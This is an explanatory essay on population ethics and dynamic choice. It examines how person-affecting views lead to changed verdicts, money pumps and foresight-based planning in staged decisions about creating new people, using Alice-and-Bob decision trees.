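# Myopic, Sophisticated and Resolute Choice in Staged Decisions to Create New Beings

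## How a verdict can change once a new being exists

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be, such as whether to have a child. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the fact that a new person would have a good life gives anyone a reason to create that person. Total utilitarians think it does, because they add up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, and one more happy life makes the sum larger. Many people find this odd, and the philosopher Jan Narveson summed up their position in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

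Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* defines a person-affecting view as one on which creating a being with a good life is, all else equal, permitted but not required. A welfare level is a number for how well a life goes for the one who lives it, and in these examples any level above zero means a good life. Suppose an agent can create Bobby with a wonderful life, at welfare level 100, or create nobody, and the choice affects no one else. On a person-affecting view, she may do either. Thornley argues against such views but grants their appeal. If we decline to create someone, no existing person is worse off, so declining seems to wrong no one. The opposing intuition is that a future life could contain the joy, knowledge and love that make our own lives valuable. A companion principle forbids creating beings who would have bad lives, but it does not apply where every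 possible life is good.

Narveson's slogan works well enough for a single choice, but difficulties appear when a second choice follows. Once an agent who accepts the slogan has created someone, that person is among those she favours making happy. She may then think that a plan she made before that person existed is wrong, although she has learned nothing new and given up none of her principles.

### Four accounts of who counts

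How and when a verdict changes depends on the details of the view. The forum post *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped* (Shah, 2022) argues that people with Narveson's intuition will accept trades that together lose them money for nothing. In a comment on the post, Thornley sorted person-affecting views into four families.

Presentism counts only those who exist at the time of choice. Necessitarianism counts only those who will exist whichever available option the agent chooses. The actual-people view, which Thornley calls actualism, counts only those who in fact exist at some time, given what the agent will do. This includes future people who will exist, but not people who merely could have existed. W. V. Quine held something like this view. On the harm-minimising view, which excludes no one at the outset, one should minimise the total amount by which the people in an outcome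 fall short of the best they could have had. Someone who never exists adds nothing to that total. "Harm" is used here in a technical sense: a choice harms a person if some other available choice would have left that person better off.

Presentists and necessitarians mostly agree in practice, because the agent could usually do something to prevent the existence of a person who does not exist yet. Thornley gives a contrived case in which they disagree. The last creature on Earth is about to die and can leave the planet pristine or wreck it. An alien will soon be born far away and will later travel to Earth. Wrecking the planet does not matter for a presentist, since the alien does not exist yet, but it does for a necessitarian, because the alien will exist whatever the dying creature does.

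The verdicts of the two views also change at different moments. Ben Millwood, another commenter on Shah's post, imagined someone deciding whether to pay for a benefit to a child whose mother has just gone into labour. He complained that a presentist would want to ring the hospital first to ask whether the child had been born. Michael St. Jules replied that only presentists have this problem. A necessitarian's verdict changes earlier, at about the time of conception, when it is settled who the child will be. The necessitarian does learn something at that point.

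### The two-stage case

Philosophers and economists draw successive choices as a decision tree. Each node is a point where the agent chooses, each branch from it is an option, and each path ends in an outcome. A plan consists of one choice for each node the agent would reach by following it. The menu at a node is the set of outcomes still available there. Menus can only shrink as the agent moves through the tree, because every choice closes off some paths.

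A tree with two nodes is enough to produce the change of verdict. This example and its numbers come from the first case in Gustafsson (2024), *The Need for Merely Possible People*. Alice already exists, and at the first node the agent decides whether to create Bob. If the agent doesn't create him, Alice has a welfare of 3 and the decision ends there. If the agent does, a second node offers two ways to divide welfare: 2 for Alice and 5 for Bob, or 4 for Alice and 1 for Bob. A parent with one child might face a similar choice if a sibling would be good for the first child provided that she keeps most of the parent's attention, and bad for her otherwise.

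The agent has three plans: not to create Bob, to create him and then favour him, or to create him and then favour Alice. All three outcomes are available at the first node, and the two in which Bob exists remain available at the second. Gustafsson adds that the agent, while at the first node, has no voluntary control over what she will choose at the second. She can only form an intention about it.

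He also calls the sequence crucial. If the agent chose among the three outcomes in a single act, she could not later reconsider the remaining two. By the second node Bob exists, or at least his existence is guaranteed. A necessitarian counts him as long as his existence is guaranteed, whereas a presentist counts him only if he already exists. The simplest assumption is that he already exists, so that both count him.

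To see what an agent prefers at each node, let the value of an outcome be the sum of welfare over the people who count at that node:

V(x, n) = Σ w(i, x), summed over every person i who counts at node n

Here x is an outcome, n is a node, and w(i, x) is person i's welfare in x. A person who does not exist in x adds nothing to the sum. In the formula, only the list of people who count can vary from one node to the next.

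For a presentist or a necessitarian, only Alice's interests count at the first node, because Bob does not exist yet and the agent's choice determines whether he ever will. The best plan is to create Bob and then favour Alice, which is worth 4 to Alice, compared with 3 if Bob is not created and 2 if he is created and favoured. At the second node Bob exists whatever the agent chooses, so his interests count too. Favouring him now yields a total of 2 + 5 = 7, while favouring Alice yields 4 + 1 = 5, so the agent who planned to favour Alice now judges that she should favour Bob.

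| Outcome | Presentist or necessitarian, first node | Presentist or necessitarian, second node | Total view, first node | Total view, second node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Bob; Alice has 3 | 3 | off the menu | 3 | off the menu |
| Alice has 2, Bob has 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Alice has 4, Bob has 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Gustafsson reaches the second verdict without assuming utilitarianism or adding up welfare. If we swap the names in the outcome where Alice has 2 and Bob has 5, Alice has 5 and Bob has 2, and both are better off than in the outcome where Alice has 4 and Bob has 1. Anyone who thinks that it makes no moral difference which of the two gets which life, and that an outcome is better if it is better for everyone who counts, must therefore prefer 2 and 5 to 4 and 1. Someone who cared only about the worse off of the two would agree, since 2 is more than 1.

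The reversal can happen even if Bob's welfare has some weight before he exists. Once he exists, favouring him lowers Alice's welfare by 2 and raises his by 4, so it is the better choice whenever a unit of Bob's welfare weighs more than half as much as a unit of Alice's. The verdict therefore changes for any agent who gives Bob less than half weight before he exists and more than half afterwards. Shah mentions a "moderate" version of Narveson's position, on which creating happy people has only a tenth of the usual value. With that discount, the three outcomes in this tree are worth 4.1 (create Bob, favour Alice), 3 (no Bob) and 2.5 (create Bob, favour Bob) at the first node. This is the presentist's ranking, and the same reversal follows if Bob has full weight once he exists. An agent so partial to Alice that she gives Bob less than half weight even after creating him would keep to her plan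 of favouring Alice, but she would have to tell Bob that his interests matter less because he came second.

### Dynamic inconsistency

An agent's evaluations are dynamically inconsistent when the plan she ranks highest at one node includes a later choice that she will rank below an available alternative when she gets there, even though everything has gone as she expected. The last condition is needed because people often revise plans when they learn something new, and that is not puzzling. The presentist in the two-stage case learns nothing new, since she knew from the beginning that Bob would exist at the second node and what each division would give him.

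The classic treatment comes from economics and concerns consumption rather than the creation of people. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a consumer who must spread a fixed stock of consumption over a period of time. The consumer gives each future date a weight that depends on how far away it is, and draws up the plan that is best by those weights. Strotz concluded that a consumer who is free to reconsider later will generally not keep to the plan, even if everything has turned out as he expected. As time passes, every date moves closer and takes on a new weight, and the plan that was best under the old weights need not be best under the new ones.

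Strotz found one exception, which he called the harmony case. In his model, plans stay consistent if and only if the consumer discounts at a constant rate, meaning that the weight on satisfaction t years away is λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so a consumer who divides his spending between those two years in 1956 will still choose the same division in 1957.

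In the two-stage case the weights attach to people instead of dates, but the mechanism is much the same. Bob's weight relative to Alice's is 0 at the first node and 1 at the second, and a plan that is best at one ratio is not best at the other. Holding the ratio fixed removes the problem, and the total view does this by counting Bob throughout. At the first node, someone who holds this view values the outcomes at 7, 5 and 3 and plans to create Bob and favour him. At the second, she compares 7 with 5 and keeps to the plan. No choice of numbers could make her reverse her plan, because on the total view an outcome's value depends only on what the outcome contains, not on the node at which she evaluates it.

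The total utilitarian's plan is consistent, but adherents of person-affecting views will see a drawback. It leaves Alice with 2, when she could have had 3 in a world without Bob or 4 in a world with him. Thornley notes that people often object to views like total utilitarianism because they sometimes allow us to make particular people worse off in order to create more people.

On the harm-minimising view, one of the four person-affecting views, the agent's ranking does not reverse in this tree. The best that Alice could have is 4 and the best that Bob could have is 5. Leaving Bob uncreated gives a total shortfall of 1, all of it Alice's. Creating and favouring him gives 2, and creating him but favouring Alice gives 4. The agent therefore does best, on this view, not to create Bob, and if she reached the second node she would still prefer favouring Bob to favouring Alice. When two outcomes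 contain the same people, each person's best possible level appears in both shortfall totals and cancels out, so the view ranks the outcomes by total welfare. A harm-minimiser can reverse her ranking only between outcomes that differ in who exists, when the loss of an option lowers the best that someone could have had.

The actual-people view is harder to classify, because who counts depends on what the agent will do. If she will not create Bob, he is merely possible, and at the first node she ranks the outcomes as a presentist does. If she will create him, he counts from the start, and she ranks the outcomes as a total utilitarian does. Gustafsson bases an objection on the first case.

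Dynamic inconsistency is a fact about an agent's rankings. It leaves open what she does about it, whether she ends up badly, and whether her changed verdict is a fault or a proper response to the arrival of a person with interests of his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) distinguishes preferences that shift over time from stable preferences that run in a circle, as when someone prefers one job to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. The plain intuition that Shah criticises is of the circular sort. A presentist has an orderly ranking at each node, but the two rankings differ.

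### Four ways of choosing

An agent whose verdicts will change can proceed in several ways. A myopic agent judges each step as if its immediate result were final. A naive agent starts on the plan that looks best at the time without asking whether it will later depart from that plan. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and chooses the best first step given them. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and carries it out even at steps where it would by then choose otherwise.

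Strotz described most of these ideas under other names. His "spendthrift" does not recognise that he will disobey his own plan, and so keeps making plans and abandoning them. A consumer who does recognise it has two remedies. He can precommit by removing the later options or attaching a penalty to them, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast before sailing past the Sirens. Or he can look for the best plan among those that he will actually follow, which Strotz called consistent planning. Sophisticated choice developed from consistent planning and usually works by backward induction, which means solving the tree from its last node to its first. Gustafsson refers to two later economists for naive choice, Robert Pollak (1968, on consistent planning) and Peter Hammond (1976, on changing tastes).

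Resolute choice came later, and philosophers have done most to defend it. The usual reference is Edward McClennen's book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), and David Gauthier and Michael Bratman have argued for related positions. Resolve differs from precommitment because a resolute agent reaches the second node with both options open and keeps to her plan anyway, whereas Ulysses, tied to the mast, has no choice left to make.

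Foresight and resoluteness are also two standard replies to money pumps, as Gustafsson notes in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). A money pump is a series of trades, each favoured by the agent's own ranking, that leaves her with a sure and pointless loss. An agent with foresight may refuse the first trade because she sees the last one coming, and a resolute agent may keep to her plan and refuse a trade she would otherwise accept.

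Writers use the word "actualism" for two separate views. Some use it for the actual-people view. Others use it for the thesis that what an agent ought to do now depends on what she would do later, and not merely on what she could do later. Possibilism is the rival thesis that it depends on what she could do. Gustafsson points out that backward induction is actualist in the second sense, and that decision theorists call a form of possibilism "naive choice". A person can accept either thesis and still count everyone's welfare, including Bob's.

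The word "myopic" is also easy to misread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats "naïve" and "myopic" as two names for one approach, in which an agent assumes that every path through the tree is open to her and sets off on the best one. Economists have also used "myopia" to mean caring less about a satisfaction because it is distant, which is the sense in Strotz's title. The definitions above separate naive from myopic agents because they make different mistakes. A naive agent looks all the way to the ends of the tree and is wrong only about what she herself will do later. A myopic agent looks no further than the next branch, following what Shah calls a local decision rule, one that takes no account of future actions. In the two-stage case, a naive agent has all the numbers she needs at the first node, but the tree assigns no welfare to Alice and Bob between Bob's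 creation and the division, so a myopic agent's first step will depend on what she takes that interim result to be.

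## Myopic and naive choice: taking each step as it looks now

Neither a myopic agent nor a naive one tries to predict her own later choices. This has attractions for someone with a person-affecting view. A parent deciding whether to have a second child may have little idea how she will weigh that child's needs once she has met the child. To plan around her later judgments, she would have to know what they will be and trust herself to act on them. She can choose myopically by comparing only the options in front of her, or naively with just a list of the outcomes she could reach.

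Both strategies also take into account the interests of whoever exists at the time, so once Bob exists, his interests count in full, whatever was planned before. *Money-Pump Arguments* relies on a general principle of this kind, Decision-Tree Separability, on which the rationality of an option at a node depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach. By the second node of the two-stage case, the agent can no longer reach the outcome in which Bob never exists, so on this principle that outcome has no bearing on how to treat him. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz makes the related suggestion that rationality in action is a local requirement that applies to each choice, not to the series as a whole.

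A series of choices may serve an agent's concerns badly even when each choice seems well suited to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a dynamic choice problem.

### The naive planner in the two-stage case

Suppose a naive presentist faces the two-stage case. At the first node only Alice counts, and the best plan is to create Bob and then favour Alice, who would have 4. The agent therefore creates Bob. At the second node the agent applies the same procedure to the two remaining outcomes. Bob now counts too, so favouring him is better, with a total of 7 rather than 5. Alice ends up with 2, but she would have had 3 if the agent had done nothing.

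A naive necessitarian makes the same two choices. Each agent aims for the outcome she ranks highest but gets the one she ranks lowest, even though she has no bad luck and no false beliefs about the world.

An agent can choose naively even when she knows what she would do later. Gustafsson, whose target is the actual-people view, stipulates that the agent knows at the first node what she would do at the second, and he defines naive choice as leaving that knowledge out of the deliberation. Some people think this is the right attitude to take in ethics, because an agent should not get out of a duty by predicting that she will fail to carry it out. That argument has less force here, because the agent favours Bob at the second node when her own view by then requires it, not out of weakness or laziness.

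The strategy doesn't limit how much Alice can lose. The agent switches whenever Bob gains more from the switch than Alice loses. If favouring Bob gave him 50 and left Alice with 0, the agent would still create him in the hope of getting 4 for Alice, and would still switch, because 50 is more than 5. Alice would then have lost all 3 units she had.

### A tree that separates myopic from naive choice

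A second decision tree settles what a myopic agent would do, which the two-stage case leaves open. If the agent does not create Bob, Alice again has 3. If the agent creates him, Alice has 2 and Bob has 1, but the agent can later raise Alice to 4 and leave Bob at 1.

| Outcome | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not create Bob | 3 | does not exist |
| She creates Bob and does nothing more | 2 | 1 |
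| She creates Bob and takes the later option | 4 | 1 |

A family could be in this position if a second child would mean a hard year of divided attention for the first but would later be good company for her.

The myopic presentist compares 3 with 2 and refuses to create Bob. The naive presentist looks to the end of the tree, sees that Alice can get 4, and creates him. At the second node she carries out her plan, since the later option is better for Alice and no worse for Bob. The agent's verdicts never reverse in this case, but the myopic presentist still misses the best outcome for Alice, the only person she cares about.

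In the discussion under Shah's post, Michael St. Jules pointed out that a purely local decision rule would undervalue anything whose benefits depend on a later choice. People who followed one would invest too little in education and research. Many would not work, since they work only for what they will buy later. Even eating would be difficult, because getting food and eating it are separate actions. He doubted that anyone should treat such a rule as an ideal.

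Myopic choice can protect Alice, but only by accident. In the two-stage case, if Alice has 2.5 in the period before the division, the myopic agent compares 2.5 with 3 and declines to create Bob. This leaves Alice better off than the naive agent would. If she has 3.5 instead, the myopic agent creates Bob and then favours him, so Alice ends up with 2.

### Shah's three trades

When the naive planner in the two-stage case leaves Alice worse off, Bob at least exists as a result. Shah aimed to show a worse outcome, in which trades leave the world exactly as it was except that the agent has less money. His example uses three worlds that differ only in whether a possible person exists and how happy she is. She doesn't exist in the first, is slightly happy in the second, and is very happy in the third.

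| Trade | Change | Payment | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | From no person to a slightly happy person | receive $0.01 | +$0.01 |
| Improvement | From a slightly happy person to a very happy one | pay $1.00 | −$0.99 |
| Cancellation | From a very happy person to no person | receive $0.01 | −$0.98 |

Narveson's slogan seems to support each step. Making happy people is neutral, so the agent accepts the creation trade to gain a cent. The improvement trade makes a person happy, which is worth paying a dollar for. The cancellation trade replaces a happy person with nobody. If it was neutral to add that person, it should be neutral to leave them out, so the agent accepts this trade for another cent. The agent ends up with the original outcome but 98 cents poorer.

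Giving happy new people some value does not prevent the loss if the value is small. Suppose the agent holds the moderate version of the intuition, with its weight of a tenth, and the possible person's very happy life is worth 2 units at full weight. She will accept the creation trade for nothing, pay 1 unit for the improvement, and then accept half a unit for the cancellation, because she counts cancelling as a loss of only 0.2 units. She ends up half a unit down.

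This describes a myopic agent. A naive agent instead compares all the points where she could stop. Making only the creation trade is better than making no trades, by a cent. Going on to the improvement is better than stopping at creation. But making no trades is better than stopping after the improvement, since the possible person's existence is neutral and the two trades together lose her 99 cents. Every stopping point is worse than some other, so she can't follow the ordinary rule of picking an option that nothing beats.

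*Money-Pump Arguments* considers a more lenient rule for such cases. An option is permissible unless some rival beats both it and everything it beats. Applied to Shah's trades, the rule excludes making all three, because that outcome beats only stopping after the improvement, and making none beats both. The other three stopping points remain permissible. The naive agent may therefore set out to make two trades and end with a very happy person. After those two trades, she can either stop or cancel, and she prefers cancelling by a cent. The rule allows her to lose the 98 cents, although it does not force her to.

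### What each family of views refuses

Thornley replied that none of the four main families of person-affecting views falls for these trades. Each refuses at some point:

- Presentists refuse the improvement trade. The possible person does not exist yet, so the dollar would buy nothing for anyone who counts.
- Necessitarians also refuse the improvement trade, because it is not the case that the possible person will exist whatever they choose.
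- Holders of the actual-people view may refuse the cancellation trade. If they refuse it, the possible person will in fact exist, and her welfare counts.
- Harm-minimisers refuse the creation trade. In the world where the possible person is slightly happy she falls short of what she could have had, while in the world without her nobody is short of anything but a cent.

The harm-minimiser's refusal is perhaps the easiest of the four to sympathise with. Lukas Gloor, another commenter, also thought the creation trade was the most dubious. He imagined a selfish millionaire who accepts $1,000 to have a child who will be raised with the means of a family in the bottom tenth of American incomes. The child will be reasonably happy but struggle a good deal. Gloor thought this was bad when the millionaire could have had a child with far better prospects, but neutral when a poor, devoted family has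 a child in the same circumstances, since that family is doing all it can.

Two of the refusals, however, depend on the agent foreseeing the later trades. St. Jules noted that harm-minimisers would make the creation trade if they did not expect the improvement to become available. A myopic harm-minimiser considers only the current choice between nobody and a slightly happy person plus a cent. She sees no better life available for that person, so she finds no shortfall in creating them and makes the trade. She then pays for the improvement, which removes a shortfall she can now see. Finally, she accepts the cancellation, because someone who never exists has no shortfall.

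The myopic necessitarian makes the same choices. If the improvement trade were her last choice, the possible person would exist whether or not she accepted it, so that person counts and the improvement is worth the dollar. At the next step, the cancellation trade makes the person's existence depend on her choice again, so the person no longer counts and she takes the cent. A necessitarian refuses the improvement only if she takes into account that cancellation is still to come.

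| View | Myopic agent | Naive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Narveson's plain intuition | makes all three trades, loses $0.98 | may make all three and lose $0.98 |
| Presentism | stops after creation, gains $0.01 | stops after creation, gains $0.01 |
| Necessitarianism | makes all three trades, loses $0.98 | stops after creation, gains $0.01 |
| Harm-minimising view | makes all three trades, loses $0.98 | makes no trades |

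The table assumes that all three trades happen before the possible person exists. It leaves out the actual-people view because someone who holds that view judges a trade partly by what she will do later.

Shah accepted most of Thornley's reply. He agreed that the views philosophers defend mostly escape this pump, but said he was targeting the intuition of people who have not studied population ethics. He had described the families, apart from the actual-people view, to one such person, who found them all ridiculous and was somewhat less put off by the intuition in the post. This is only one anecdote, but it is believable that few people start out as necessitarians. Thornley answered that the argument then gives those people a reason to move to a person-affecting view that no one can pump, and that giving up such views altogether would need a different argument.

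One could also revise the intuition directly, by treating the move from a happy person to nobody as a loss equal to all the welfare she would have had. The agent would then refuse to cancel for a cent. Shah granted that this blocks the money pump, but objected that the revised view gives no guidance until someone specifies the default. If humanity will survive unless something goes wrong, then reducing the risk of extinction prevents a move from many happy people to none, and the view strongly supports it. If the default is extinction, the same work causes a move from no people to many happy ones, and the view treats it as neutral.

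### When the person already exists

St. Jules observed that Thornley's reply holds if all the trades take place before the possible person would be born and the agent knows about them in advance. Suppose instead that the agent makes the creation trade, the person is born, and only then does someone offer the improvement. Presentists and necessitarians will now pay the dollar, because she exists and counts on either view. But nobody can still offer the cancellation trade in its original form. It would have to mean either killing her or moving to a world in which she had never been born, and no such world is available any more. The agent can turn it down. Shah had said much the same to a commenter who thought the intuition would license murder: it allows an agent to prevent a happy person from coming into existence, and says nothing in favour of killing one who is already there. (For a digital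 mind, which its makers might delete or restore from a copy, the line between the two may be harder to draw.)

So the presentist and the necessitarian, whether myopic or naive, end up 99 cents poorer, with a very happy person in the world. They lose slightly more money than the victim of the full pump. As in the two-stage case, where she planned to create Bob and favour Alice, a naive agent makes a plan that she later abandons. Before the birth she plans to take the cent and refuse to pay for the improvement, but after the birth she finds that she has to pay. St. Jules added that an agent who foresaw this would not make the creation trade.

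### Pointless losses and transfers

The agent who makes all three of Shah's trades has given up 98 cents, and nobody has gained except whoever traded with her. The agent who pays after the birth has given up 99 cents, but a person is much happier. Only the first agent is the victim of a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* explains the difference using the notion of a souring, which is an outcome that is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about and the same in every other respect. A money pump has to leave the agent with a souring of something she could have kept. The original world minus 98 cents is a souring of the original world, but a world with an extra, very happy person is not.

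By that test, the naive planner in the two-stage case has not been money-pumped. Alice suffers a real loss, with 2 instead of 3, but Bob gets a life at level 5. This is a transfer, if one can speak of a transfer to someone who would otherwise not have existed. Whether it was worth making depends on which of the agent's two standards one applies. The outcome is worse than not creating Bob by the standard the agent holds at the first node, where he does not count, but better by the one held at the second, with a total of 7 against 3. Someone who cares about Alice can fairly complain about how the agent treated her, but the agent did not give something up for nothing.

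A small change to the case does produce a pointless loss. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, describe a pump that works on any naive or myopic agent whose preference between two options will foreseeably reverse. They show that people who dislike betting on poorly understood risks can prefer X to Y now but be certain to prefer Y to X once they learn the answer to some question, whatever the answer is. Suppose such an agent starts with a slightly improved version of Y. She trades it for a slightly worsened version of X, which she still prefers. When she learns the answer, she trades that for plain Y, even though she could have kept the improved version.

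The same construction applies to Alice and Bob. Suppose an arrangement is already in place under which the agent will create Bob and favour him. Settling this early spares Alice some trouble, so she gets 2.5 and Bob gets 5. At the first node, the agent can keep the arrangement or cancel it. If she cancels, she can either not create Bob, or create him and decide later whether to favour him or Alice. A naive presentist or necessitarian considers only Alice's welfare, which is 2.5 under the arrangement, 3 without Bob, and 4 if the agent cancels, creates Bob and favours Alice. So the agent cancels and creates him. At the second node she favours Bob, which leaves Alice with 2 and Bob with 5. Keeping the arrangement would have given Alice 2.5 and Bob the same 5.

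Myopic agents lose in the same way if, once Bob is created, Alice has 4 and Bob has 1 until the agent decides otherwise, because creating Bob then looks like an immediate gain for Alice.

This time the same two people exist in both outcomes, Alice is worse off, and Bob is no better off. The agent cannot appeal to her change of standard either, because by both standards she prefers the arrangement she cancelled. At the first node she ranks 2.5 above 2 for Alice, and at the second she ranks a total of 7.5 above 7. Naive presentists and necessitarians escape Shah's pump but not this one.

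The presentist differs from the agent in the original case because her preferences among final outcomes change. Elga and Gustafsson assume that those preferences stay fixed and that only the agent's preferences among gambles shift as she learns more, so their argument does not simply carry over to show that the presentist's preferences are irrational. She can say that Bob's arrival gave her a reason she did not have before. But this justifies her choice at the second node, whereas the waste happened at the first, where she gave up the arrangement for a plan that she was never going to carry out.

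It is natural, then, to blame the strategy before the moral view. Rabinowicz distinguishes the claim that a trader can exploit an agent with certain preferences from the claim that this shows the preferences to be irrational. He reports McClennen's opinion that money pumps work only against short-sighted, "myopic" choosers. He says he once argued similarly, but then found a pump that also exploits agents who look ahead, if their preferences are circular. *Money-Pump Arguments* also finds the standard pump unconvincing, because an agent who knows the whole set-up in advance can see that some of the trades are not in her interest. Shah used the trades to illustrate a fault in how the intuition ranks outcomes, not to recommend choosing one trade at a time, and the fault would remain if nobody offered a trade. This defence of Shah's argument holds for the plain intuition, whose ranking is circular,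 but not for the presentist, who loses the half unit only because she did not ask at the first node what she would want at the second.

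## Sophisticated choice: planning around one's own later verdict

A sophisticated agent predicts her own later choices much as she would predict another person's. If she could reach an outcome but would later turn it down, she doesn't count it among her options when she plans.

### Backward induction in the two-stage case

A presentist or necessitarian who applies backward induction to the two-stage case starts at the second node. There she would choose the division that favours Bob, which has a total of 7, over the one that favours Alice, which has a total of 5. Creating Bob would therefore leave Alice with 2. At the first node, only Alice counts, and she has 3 if Bob never exists, so the agent declines to create him.

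A naive agent with the same values leaves Alice with 2. Foresight also prevents the loss in the case with the arrangement, where the naive presentist made Alice half a unit worse off without benefiting Bob. A sophisticated presentist also cancels the arrangement, but she then doesn't create Bob, and Alice gets 3.

All this depends on a prediction about what the agent would do at a node she never reaches, and such predictions raise a common worry. By her own standard at the first node, creating Bob would be a mistake. Someone who has just made one mistake may make another, so she might go on to favour Alice. If she expected to do so, she would have a good reason to create Bob.

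In a footnote, Gustafsson points out that this worry does not affect his case, because each choice that backward induction recommends there is final, with no further choice after it. Suppose that creating Bob were rational. The agent would then arrive at the second node without having made a mistake, and would have no reason to doubt herself. She would favour Bob, and Alice would have 2. But in that case creating Bob was not rational, since Alice could have had 3. The argument assumes only that an agent who has made no mistakes so far will continue to choose rationally. (Gustafsson uses the same induction against the actual-people view.)

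An agent who gives Bob some weight before he exists may create him even with perfect foresight. Let w be the weight she gives a unit of his welfare at the first node, relative to a unit of Alice's. She knows that she will favour Bob if she creates him, so creating him is worth 2 + 5w to her, while not creating him is worth 3. She therefore creates him if w is above one fifth and declines if it is below, as on the moderate view, where w is one tenth. If w is between one fifth and one half, she still ranks creating Bob and then favouring Alice highest, but she knows that she will not carry out that plan, so she creates him to get her second choice, the outcome in which he exists and does well.

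### What foresight costs

With Alice at 4 and Bob at 1, Alice would be better off than she is without Bob, and Bob would have a good life. Nobody would have a complaint about being created or about losing out to someone new. The agent could bring this outcome about by making two choices, each open to her when she reaches it. But unless she can bind herself in advance, she cannot trust herself to make the second choice, so she does not try.

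Oddly, the option that is more generous to Bob keeps him from existing. If the agent could only divide welfare as 4 for Alice and 1 for Bob, she would create him, and both he and Alice would benefit. When she can also give him 5, she foresees that she would do so, and therefore never creates him.

Alice's loss can be as large as we like. Suppose that at the second node the agent could give Alice 100 and Bob 1, or Alice 2 and Bob 150. The agent would compare the totals, 101 and 152, and choose the larger. She foresees this and so does not create Bob, which leaves Alice with 3 when she could have had 100.

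Alice is better off with the sophisticated agent than with the naive one, but a total utilitarian would prefer the naive agent's result. The sophisticated agent would prefer it too if she reached the second node, but she makes sure that she never does.

### Frustrating one's own later choices

Ben Millwood, who came across Shah's post in 2024, found this last feature unreasonable. He was responding to Michael St. Jules's remark that a presentist who expects to pay for an improvement after a child's birth should refuse to create the child. Millwood thought that an ethical system should not lead its followers to deliberately prevent themselves from later choosing the option that would then seem best to them. He traced the problem to the change of verdict at birth, which he had ridiculed with the call to the hospital. He admitted that he had little to offer beyond incredulity.

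St. Jules did not think that frustrating one's later choices was much of a problem, and compared it with two puzzles that don't involve creating people. In the first, which goes back to Derek Parfit, a driver who is good at reading faces finds a hitchhiker stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if he is going to pay on arrival. A selfish hitchhiker would have no reason to pay once in town, so the driver leaves him behind, and the hitchhiker wishes he could remove his later freedom to refuse. In the second, an agent whose utilities have no upper limit can prefer a gamble to every prize it might yield, so she can foresee wanting to give up whatever she wins.

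Theories other than person-affecting views can therefore also give an agent reason to obstruct her later self. But many philosophers regard these cases as problems for the theories that produce them, so the comparison may show only that presentism shares a problem with other theories.

St. Jules also offered an example meant to make the behaviour look sensible. Someone would like a child but finds the work of being a good parent too much trouble. There are three options:

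- Have no child.
- Have a child and be a mediocre parent. The parent is better off than with no child, and the child's life is worth living but only okay.
- Have a child and be a devoted parent. The parent is worse off than with no child, and the child is much better off than with a mediocre parent.

The numbers from the two-stage case fit this example if the parent replaces Alice and the child replaces Bob. The parent has 3 without a child, 4 as a mediocre parent whose child has 1, and 2 as a devoted parent whose child has 5.

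St. Jules first compared the options in pairs. Mediocre parenting is better than having no child, because the parent gains and the child is no worse off. Devoted parenting is better than mediocre parenting, because the child gains more than the parent loses. Having no child is better than devoted parenting, because devotion would leave the parent worse off and a child who never exists loses nothing. With all three options available, St. Jules would choose to have no child, because mediocre parenting is "not really an option" when one could be a devoted parent, and devotion is worse for the parent than childlessness. The parent thwarts her own preference for a child with mediocre parenting, but nobody else is worse off, so St. Jules concluded that this was entirely her own business.

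The conclusion is appealing, and many people reason this way about getting a dog. But mediocre parenting could be ruled out for either of two reasons. On the predictive reading, the parent knows that she will be devoted once the child is there. On the moral reading, it would be wrong to be a mediocre parent when she could be a devoted one, whatever she would in fact do. St. Jules's wording fits the moral reading better, since he said that mediocre parenting would not be "impartially permissible". Backward induction uses only the prediction. The two readings give different results for someone who knows that she would be a mediocre parent and would not much mind. By backward induction, she should have the child, while the moral reading still counts against it.

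The moral reading also answers Millwood. We don't usually accuse someone of sabotaging herself when she declines to make a promise because she knows she would feel bound to keep it. A child's claims on a parent are a little like the obligations a promise creates. A prospective parent can accept that the claims would be genuine and still prefer not to incur them.

The idea that the choice is the agent's own business does not carry over to the two-stage case. The prospective parent is herself worse off for her caution, whereas Alice gets 3 instead of 4 because of how someone else expects to behave. Alice could reasonably ask the agent to behave differently, and "I know I wouldn't" is a poor reply because the agent will be the one making the choice.

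### A pump that foresight does not stop

Comparing the options in pairs, as St. Jules did, gives a cyclic ranking. He avoided this problem by choosing from all three at once. An agent who meets the options one after another, and predicts her later choices by comparing options in pairs, still faces it. Shah considered repairing the plain intuition by telling the agent what she would later choose, but he did not expect this to work very well.

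Take four outcomes involving one person who already exists and one who might:

| Outcome | Existing person | New person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | does not exist |
| A-minus | 15 | does not exist |
| B | 11 | 30 |
| C | 21 | 10 |

Suppose the agent compares outcomes two at a time and treats the new person's existence as neutral. If both outcomes contain the same people, she prefers the larger total. If only one contains the new person, she considers only how the existing person fares. She then prefers A to B (20 against 11 for the existing person), B to C (41 against 31 in total) and C to A (21 against 20 for the existing person). This is the prospective parent's circle, with A as no child, B as devoted parenting and C as mediocre parenting. A-minus is A with 5 units thrown away, and she still prefers it to B because 15 is more than 11.

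The standard money pump for such a ranking starts the agent at A and offers her C, then B in place of C, then A-minus in place of B. A myopic agent accepts all three trades. The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that the agent could see where the trades lead, and backward induction supports his objection. An agent who looks ahead knows she would take A-minus over B at the last trade, so the middle trade is in effect a choice between A-minus and C, and she would keep C. The first trade is then a choice between C and A, so she accepts it and stops there, ending with C and wasting nothing.

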